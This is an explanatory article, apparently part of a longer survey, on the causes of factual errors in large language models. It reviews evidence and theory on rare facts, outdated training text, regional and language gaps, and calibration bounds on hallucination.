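# Causes of factual errors in large language models: missing, skewed and outdated training data, and overfitting to spurious features

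## What a factual error is and how models learn facts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. Companies train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the trained models can then produce many correct statements about things like capitals, chemical symbols and the plots of novels. They also produce false statements, often in the same tone and with no warning. Researchers disagree about what causes these errors.

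A small error shows how hard the question is. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3 is an open model with about 600 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training). The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

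The model could have given a wrong birthday for several reasons. Kalai is not a celebrity, so the date may appear on only one page of DeepSeek's training text, or nowhere. Some page may give a wrong date. The model may also have learned a pattern unrelated to Kalai. Databases sometimes fill in 1 January when they lack a birthday, and a model trained on thousands of such records could well put extra weight on that day. Or the weights may encode the right date, but this question failed to bring it out. Outdated text is about the only cause we can rule out, since birthdays do not change, though it could explain an error about Kalai's employer. None of these causes explains why the model didn't say "I don't know", a perfectly good answer that the prompt all but invited.

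The three dates differ, which is some evidence about the cause of the error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choice among likely continuations. They distinguish these from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained a common misconception. Giving three dates in three tries looks like confabulation, which is evidence against a single, widely copied false date as the cause. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but fails to produce it.

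### Factual errors and their neighbours

A factual error is a statement by a model that is false when the user asks the question. A model that names someone who left office last month as the current prime minister makes a factual error, even though the answer was once correct.

Models also produce false sentences by misreading a document that the user has supplied. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a passage giving the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres, or 1,083 feet, and answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall. The correct figure was in the passage, so a gap in the training text doesn't explain the mistake. Models can also reason incorrectly from correct facts. In another of Brunello's examples, Nick has ten apples, sells four, eats half of what remains and buys two more. The model correctly works out that three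 are left after the eating, but then continues as if there were six and arrives at eight apples instead of five.

A single long answer can contain all of these failures, but it is useful to measure them separately because a model that summarises documents well may still do badly at answering from memory, or vice versa. For this reason, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scores faithfulness to a given document on one test and answers from memory on another.

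Factual errors in language models are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers use the word in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any claim that the source document did not support, even if the claim was true. After general-purpose chatbots arrived, many papers used it to mean fluent but false text. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because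 it is true.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judge hallucination against the model's training data and the user's input, and factuality against the world. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris Games where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and answers Tokyo. By their definition, this is a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, count even statements that nobody can verify as hallucinations. *HalluScore* (2026), another test of question answering, reserves "hallucination" for unsupported claims about the real world and calls every other wrong output an "error".

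The most common current meaning of "hallucination" is probably a plausible false statement presented as fact, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. The choice of definition affects how to interpret reported improvements. If one team excludes outdated answers from its count and another includes them, the first may report a drop in hallucinations even though its model makes as many factual errors as before.

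### How a model learns from text

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, published with all its training data, that learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually followed would have received a slightly higher probability.

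The quantity that training tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_k)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x₁ to xₖ for the text so far, xₖ₊₁ for the token that came next, and p for the probability that the model gave to that token. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the training text. The loss is the average of a penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred.

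Nothing in this formula refers to truth. An invented case makes the consequence plain. Say the training text contains ten sentences that begin "The bridge at Velm opened in", of which seven continue with 1931 and three with 1934. The bridge in fact opened in 1934, and the seven sentences all go back to one careless guidebook. If the model gives 1931 a probability of q and 1934 the rest, its average loss on these sentences is

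$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that put 99% on the true year would have a loss of about 3.23, more than five times as high. So training pushes the model away from the truth and towards the proportions in the text. The arithmetic is the same if the seven sentences were correct when written but are now outdated, as when seven old pages name a former mayor and three recent ones name the new mayor.

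*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) states that a model flexible enough to represent any function of its input reaches the lowest possible loss when it gives each next token a probability equal to how often that token follows the context in the training text. Real models only approximate these frequencies, and on many inputs they differ from them considerably. Most questions that people type never appear word for word in the training text, so they have no frequencies to match. The model must instead extend patterns from similar text, which accounts for much of its usefulness and some of its mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper with the birthday example, points out that such a model can complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was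 born on…" with perfect spelling and still make up the date. The training text contains many examples of how dates are written but may not include his birthday.

In practice, pretraining usually favors true statements. On most subjects, a true statement appears more often than any particular false one, if only because there are many ways to be wrong and people who are right tend to agree. A model that matches the text will therefore mostly state the truth. Its accuracy still depends on the quality of the text, and it is least reliable on subjects the text rarely covers.

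Post-training turns the pretrained base model into an assistant that answers questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the steps used for Olmo 3, which are fairly typical. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response marked as better becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers and a fixed rule checks them, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result; answers that pass become more likely. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Developers often use post-training partly to reduce false statements, but it can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

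### Stored facts, confidence and misleading patterns

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. For example, a model with web search switched off uses parametric knowledge to name Paris as the capital of France. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) tests this kind of knowledge with 1,000 short factual questions, so it allows no tools. Many chatbots can now search the web, which may supply a fact missing from the weights, but the answer then depends on the pages found and on how well the model reads them.

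A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to produce a kind of calibration. If a model regularly gave 90% probability to continuations that appear only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, so training would lower them.

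A calibrated model can still give wrong answers. A model with no information about a person's birthday would be calibrated if it gave each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365. If it must then name one day, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader will see the date but not its low probability. A model can also be calibrated to text that contains errors. In the Velm example, the model matches its text perfectly when it gives 1931 a 70% probability, even though 1931 is wrong.

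Overfitting means learning details of the training data that do not hold for new data. For example, a program that predicts exam results has overfitted if it has learned that pupil number 4417 passes, because that number is no help in predicting next year's results. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and an answer that holds in the training data but does not make the answer true. In most countries the capital is also the largest city, so a model that relied on size would name Sydney rather than Canberra as the capital of Australia.

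People often treat these as one problem when they use the phrase "overfitting to spurious features", but they differ in whether more data helps. The accident of pupil 4417 would disappear in a new sample of pupils, so more data fixes it. The link between capitals and large cities is real and would appear again in any new text of the same kind, so collecting more such text could even strengthen the model's reliance on it. A question about a country where the link fails reveals the shortcut.

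Distribution shift occurs when the questions a model is asked are unlike its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. This question may be rare enough in the training text that some models answer it incorrectly.

### The competing explanations

Language models may make factual errors for four reasons. The fact may have been missing from the training text or appeared there too rarely for the model to learn it. The most exact version of this explanation is a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that relates a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The text may also have been correct when people wrote it but since gone out of date, or it may have contained falsehoods that the model reproduces. Finally, the model may have learned a misleading cue, such as the size of a city,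 instead of the fact itself.

Each of the four explanations probably accounts for some errors. The distinction matters because different causes need different fixes. For example, training on a newer copy of the web won't help a model learn a birthday that nobody ever published, and a model that picks its answers by city size will keep doing so even if the copy is cleaner.

Researchers disagree about three things. The first is whether models memorise too much, storing particular sentences when they should learn a rule, or generalise too readily, applying a rule when they need a particular fact. The second is whether a fact that a model gets wrong is missing from its weights, or is stored there but not retrieved when the question is asked, an alternative named in the title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). The third is why a model that lacks the answer still gives one, such as a specific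 day and month, when the prompt has asked it to answer only if it knows.

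## The case that facts are missing or rare in the training text

A model whose training text never mentions a person's birthday can only guess it, and a model trained on one mention among trillions of words may do little better. A few facts, such as the capital of France, appear on millions of pages, but most appear on a handful at most. Researchers call these rare facts the long tail. There is good evidence that models do worse on facts that appear on fewer pages, and that deleting the pages about a fact from the training text makes a model get it wrong, as we would expect if thin coverage causes errors.

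### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested both predictions on models whose training text was public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they would count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

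The counts are rough. The researchers checked a sample of 300 documents by hand and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten documents may therefore include only three or so that state the fact.

Questions about rare things might also just be harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues tested people with a relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, so the wording of those questions is probably not the problem, although the test did not measure what people can remember.

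The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for a little of the drop, but the missing text probably explains most of it.

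Mallen, Asai and colleagues reached similar results with less work in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page to measure its popularity. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of the questions correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller open models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, answered 15% and 16% of those 4,000 correctly. Larger models were more accurate on popular subjects but barely more accurate on obscure ones.

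The two teams disagree somewhat about the effect of model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did learn more rare facts, and that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But it rose so slowly that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts, over five million times as many as the largest one had. These forecasts are four years old and assume the same training text, so they don't limit what current models can do. The largest models of 2022 were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion.

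However, more text of the same sort may help less than hoped. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public training collections and found that a fact with many documents in one nearly always had many in the others. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the facts were in the same order in each collection. Doubling the size of a web crawl seems to add mostly pages about things that many pages already covered.

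Giving models the right document helps most on rare subjects, as expected if they lack the information. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat GPT-3 without one on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because a document would also help a model that had stored the fact but failed to recall it.

### Things that do not exist

The extreme case of a rare thing is one that appears nowhere. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 such things by recombining parts of real names, including diseases like "levamisole dermatitis" and events like the "Delta Air train crash". They searched for each name in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and kept only those with no match. They then asked models whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it began and where it happened, and counted every response that didn't abstain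 as a hallucination.

Among the six models that answered questions about the whole set, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The form of the question also mattered on a smaller set of invented terms, where Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated 6.3% of the time when asked whether a term existed and 41.6% when asked what it meant.

Models seem to respond to rare concepts, such as rare diseases, somewhat as they do to invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with real ones that were either rare (at most 15 matches in the same documents) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate on rare concepts (0.777) and much less with the rate on common ones (0.306).

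This result concerns when models decline to answer, and a model could decline equally often in both cases and still get many of the rare ones right. Some of the invented names turned out to exist. A web search flagged 4.6% of those checked, but removing them did not change the findings.

### The missing mass

The evidence so far links errors to rarity but doesn't show how many errors to expect. A line of mathematical work gives a minimum for that number. It builds on an idea Alan Turing had during the Second World War, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

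Suppose we draw statements at random from a huge source. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next one will be new is the share of our sample made up of statements that appear exactly once. This is because, if we take one statement out of the sample and treat it as the next draw, it is new exactly when it appeared only once in the full sample. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear nowhere else in the sample, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements will concern someone new. Statisticians call this unseen share of the source the missing mass.

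Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to language models. They considered "arbitrary" facts, which no one can infer from a rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday. Their setting makes accuracy easier, because every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model produces statements without any question that could mislead it.

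Say the missing mass is 20%. A model that only repeated its training text would never say anything false, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would give no probability to statements that make up 20% of the source. A calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. Of those, the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, and nothing in the training text tells them apart. So nearly all of that 20% lands on falsehoods. In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text:

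$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here M̂F is the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the source. The third term is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, and the fourth is tiny when n is large.

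The unavoidable errors concern facts that are absent from the training text, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how many are absent. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to err on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic ones such as sums. Titles of books and articles usually appear on many pages, so the theory does not explain the well-known tendency of models to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

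The theory therefore does not explain much of the long tail. BLOOM missed about three quarters of the questions that had about ten relevant documents, even though its training text probably contained most of the answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes several ways that training can produce such errors. The expected adjustment to the weights for a given fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later adjustments for more common material can overwrite it. Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into many small tokens, which makes the names harder to learn as units.

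### From judging statements to producing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the 2024 bound to cover questions and the answer "I don't know", using a different argument. They reason that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, so we can use how often a model would fail at recognising true statements to work out how often it must fail at producing them.

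The recognition task is called "Is-It-Valid". V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The probabilities in the training text, which contains only valid statements, are p, and the model's are p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. To use the model as a judge, we call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and wrong otherwise. We test this judge on statements drawn half the time from the training text and half the time uniformly at random from E. Its failure rate is err_iiv.

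Let A be the set of statements above the cutoff. The judge fails when it rejects a valid statement or accepts a wrong one. Since each kind of statement makes up half of the test, twice its failure rate is

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}$$

The second term is no larger than the total probability that the model gives to the wrong statements in A, because each of those statements has a probability above 1/|E| under the model.

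For the first term, let δ be the difference between the probability that the model gives to A and the probability that A has in the training text. Then p(not A) is at most p̂(not A) + δ. The statements below the cutoff are either wrong, in which case they count towards the model's error rate, or valid, in which case each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and all of them together have at most |V|/|E|. Adding everything up gives

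$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

When facts follow no pattern, a judge that has never seen the answer can do no better than chance, so it fails about half the time. The formula then gives an error rate close to 1 for the model, if there are many possible wrong answers and δ is small.

The gap δ measures miscalibration, so it should be small after pretraining, which tends to leave a model well calibrated. In a test OpenAI published for GPT-4, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

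### Theorem 2 and the birthday example

The theorem about rare facts applies this inequality to a simple world. Every question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, and knowing the answer to one question gives no help with any other. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". In this world, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

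$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that the model answers wrongly, when questions come up as often as they do in the training data.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N.
- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
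- |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and min means that we take the question with the fewest.
- δ is the calibration gap described above, with a cutoff adjusted for questions.

Take birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each person. Suppose there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. This gives

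$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta \;\approx\; 0.18 - \delta$$

So a well-calibrated base model would get at least 18% of these questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method does almost this well, with an error rate of at most about 20% for the same numbers.

The floor depends heavily on the size of the dataset. With one million examples instead of 100 million, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the floor drops to about 0.08. With ten thousand, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no useful floor.

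### How well the assumptions hold

Birthdays fit the theorem closely because a name reveals almost nothing about a date. Many other facts do have patterns. On PopQA, models were fairly accurate about which country even unpopular subjects belonged to, and Mallen and colleagues think the models were using clues in the names. Popularity mattered much more for questions about a person's occupation or a film's director. Where a pattern exists, a model's error rate can fall below the theorem's lower bound, but the same pattern can also lead the model to a wrong answer about a fact it has read many times.

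The theorem's error rate is also an average over questions, weighted by how often each appears in the training data. People who mostly ask about local politicians and minor novelists should expect a higher error rate than that average.

The most important limit is that the floor holds only for a model that stays calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, so we can't treat the 18% as a prediction about a finished chatbot. The theorem explains why pretraining produces a model that tends to make up birthdays, and why something afterwards has to correct that tendency.

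Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 version of the theory experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained thousands of bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based on the previous one, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts appearing exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

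They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and tried to make them miscalibrated. In one run, 27.65% of the facts appeared exactly once. When the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, the hallucination rate fell by about 40% and miscalibration rose, consistent with the theory. The model had not learned more facts, since it was about as accurate as before when asked directly for a person's details. It had become more likely to produce the biographies it had seen repeatedly. In the two GPT-2 models, however, repetition helped only at the start of training, when it lowered the hallucination rate by 8 to 10%. The experiments support the mechanism but don't show how large it is in a model trained on the web, because these were small models that learned invented facts in fine-tuning.

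Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration avoids the problem entirely only for a model that never says anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training text. Suppose that there are a million such statements, that at most a thousand of them are true, and that nothing in the training text makes any one of them more likely to be true than another. Then each has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true, and on average at least 99.9% of the innovation rate is probability given to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated.

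Das and Srivastava also give a bound that does not depend on the amount of training text. Kalai and Vempala's bound, under its weaker assumptions, shrinks as the text grows, which leaves open the possibility that enough text would end hallucination. Under the new bound, more text can still help by leaving out fewer facts, but a model that keeps producing new statements will still get some of them wrong.

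I find the assumption about new statements hard to accept outside the narrow class of arbitrary facts.

Models constantly produce new sentences that are true, by rephrasing what they have read or by combining two facts. This framework counts a statement as false if the source would never contain it, even if it is true. The paper's experiment doesn't show whether a language model's new sentences are true, because it used simple programs trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and judges decided only whether each new output could pass as a review.

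### Whose facts are rare

The theorems take the frequency of each fact as given. That frequency depends on who writes online and what they write about. A flood in a rich country may produce thousands of articles, while an equally bad one in a poor country may produce a few dozen.

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by country in *TiEBe*. They took notable events from Wikipedia's yearly pages for 22 countries, from 2015 to April 2025, and generated questions from the news reports cited there. They then tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind when the test was limited to events before 2023, which all of the models' training text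 should cover.

Accuracy on these older events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with national GDP but only 0.15 with population. We would expect this if the amount of text about a country matters more than how many people live there. But the researchers did not count documents, and some of the country figures rest on little data. For example, only about 30 of the English questions concern Congolese events before 2023.

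*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average. Despite this scarcity, most models tested in *ListQA* (2026), which asks questions whose answers are lists, scored higher on South American topics than on those of any other region outside the United States. They scored lowest on African and Asian topics. The small South American sample may fully explain this result, or accuracy may depend on how much people write about a region, wherever they live.

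The language of the question makes a separate difference. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports accuracy on a set of factual questions in twelve languages:

| Language of the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| German | 47.4% |
| English | 44.5% |
| Chinese | 36.7% |
| Hebrew | 32.0% |
| Korean | 29.9% |
| Hindi | 29.7% |

Poor understanding of the question probably explains only part of such gaps in the best current models. In *DeepSEA* (2026), which covers the languages of Southeast Asia, the score of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on mathematical reasoning fell only from 99.2 in English to 96.4 in languages with little online text, and its score on questions about a passage fell from 87.9 to 81.7. Missing facts cannot explain everything either, because a fact that a model states correctly in English must be somewhere in its weights. A different way of prompting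 the model in the twelve-language test raised its average score from 38.4% to 50.6% without new training, so some of the apparent gaps are failures of recall.

The gap between languages can also be small. Almeida and colleagues found an average difference of less than 3% between questions in English and in the local language for 10 of the 16 non-English-speaking countries in their test. The large drops were in Amharic and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea.

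A model can also answer questions about a country more accurately in a local language than in English. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,471 questions about India, written from school textbooks, exam guides and reference books and translated into 19 Indian languages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 66.9% correctly in Hindi, 62.2% in English and 56.9% in Tamil. It also scored higher than Sarvam 30B, a model of similar size trained on Indian-language text, in every Indian language tested. The two models differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that more text in a language may not be enough to teach a model facts about the places where people speak it.

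### Specialist fields

Accuracy varies by subject as well as by place. In English, Gemma 4 answered 72.7% of the Indian questions on political science correctly, but only 50.8% of those on law and 38.1% of those on sport. Jain and colleagues note that Indian sports history is largely absent from school curricula, so there may be fewer textbooks and study guides for models to learn it from.

In some professions, much of the relevant text never reaches the public web. Hospitals keep patient records confidential, companies keep their manuals private, and much of what skilled technicians do is never written down. Badhe and colleagues describe the consequences in law and medicine. Models can do well on standard bar exam questions and still invent answers about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. They also cite a study in which open models failed to identify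 about 60% of the rare diseases tested, even when the prompt described the relevant signs and symptoms. Missing facts may account for only some of those failures, because diagnosis also takes reasoning.

Jung and Gonen's results with invented medical and legal terms suggest that training a model on more text from the field is an unreliable remedy. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of one of Google's open models, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90.1% for the general version. But BioMistral 7B, another medical model, did worse than the general model it came from, at 76.0% against 66.8%, and a legal model, SaulLM 7B, did much worse, at 89.7% against 63.8%. These are small models, and the test measures whether they recognise an unknown term, not how much medicine or law they have learned.

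Search can fill many gaps in a model's knowledge of the public web, but it can't find unpublished documents. Jung and Gonen add that organisations in areas such as health and national security often can't let a model search the web at all, for safety and privacy reasons. A hospital in that position would have to supply its own documents or rely on what the model learned in training.

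## The case that the training text is out of date

A model can learn from thousands of pages that were correct when written and still give a stale answer, because the fact has since changed. Office-holders, prices, laws and medical advice all change, and the old pages usually stay online.

A model can give an outdated answer for three reasons. A fact may have changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. It may have changed before the cutoff, but recently enough that older pages still outnumber newer ones. Or the model may search the web and find an old page.

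The simplest case is a change after the training cutoff. Without search, a model whose training text ends in June 2024 can only guess who won an election that November. A larger model, or one trained on twice as much text from the same period, would have the same problem. Either could at most warn the user that the answer may have changed.

Suppose 900 pages in the training text name a town's former mayor as mayor and 100 name the present one. A model that matches these frequencies gives the former mayor a probability of 90%, and if it always picks the most likely name, it will name the former mayor every time. This can happen even if every page was correct when it was written. If about 100 pages a year name the town's current mayor, we would expect these counts after nine years of the former mayor and one of the new one. At that rate, the new mayor would need another eight years in office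 for the counts to be equal.

Real text contains more clues about which name is current. Many pages carry dates, and some say "the former mayor". A question that mentions the current year may also lead the model to give the newer name.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers often publish a single cutoff date for a model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested how well that date describes what a model has learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is low when a model predicts a text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

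Three models had trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their effective cutoff matched that date. But RedPajama, another open model, best matched versions of Wikipedia from mid-2019, even though its training text included a copy from 2023.

The reason is that RedPajama also learned from five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Even a new snapshot contains many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text that the researchers found in RedPajama's training data came from versions before 2023. Developers use programs to remove duplicates, but these missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

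Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile included its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. A version of the Pythia model trained on the Pile without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because old copies of Wikipedia pages from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

This method needs the probabilities that a model gives to each token, and companies often don't reveal them. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used only the models' answers. They had a version of DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They then checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that people could not have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. The same version of DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method then found the dates at which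 the average score dropped. The measured dates often differed from what developers had published, and from what the models said when asked:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
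| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |

A model's own answer seems to be the least reliable of the three. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so GPT-OSS-120B may have picked up the date from text about that model.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern was trained mostly on text up to early 2023 and then on a smaller amount of later text. However, at least twelve models from nine companies also dropped in February 2023. The companies may have used similar web collections, or the questions may become harder around then. Grok-4, which scored highest overall, had no drop at that point.

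Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last drop. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and had an average score of 0.19, so it must have given many wrong answers about recent events.

### Old and new answers in the same text

There is some direct evidence that older findings appear on more pages. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched Dolma, the public text collection used to train the open model OLMo 2, for the titles of thousands of Cochrane reviews. These reviews summarise the evidence on medical questions, and researchers often update them. The average number of mentions per review fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

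Their test of eight models is harder to interpret. On 512 questions where a later review had changed the verdict, the models gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41% of their answers. But a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information) would have given the outdated one about 33% of the time.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result because its test had more options. It used 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that medical organisations had revised. Each question offered the current advice, the older advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the older advice 15.1% and the two wrong answers together only 2.9%. If GPT-5 had guessed whenever it lacked the current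 advice, it would have chosen the two wrong answers about twice as often as the older advice. Most of its errors were therefore probably outdated advice it had learned, rather than guesses.

The models' accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at their cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which would fit the counts from Dolma. Still, the models do not always favor older advice. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, they were only about 25 to 54% as accurate as when asked about the current one.

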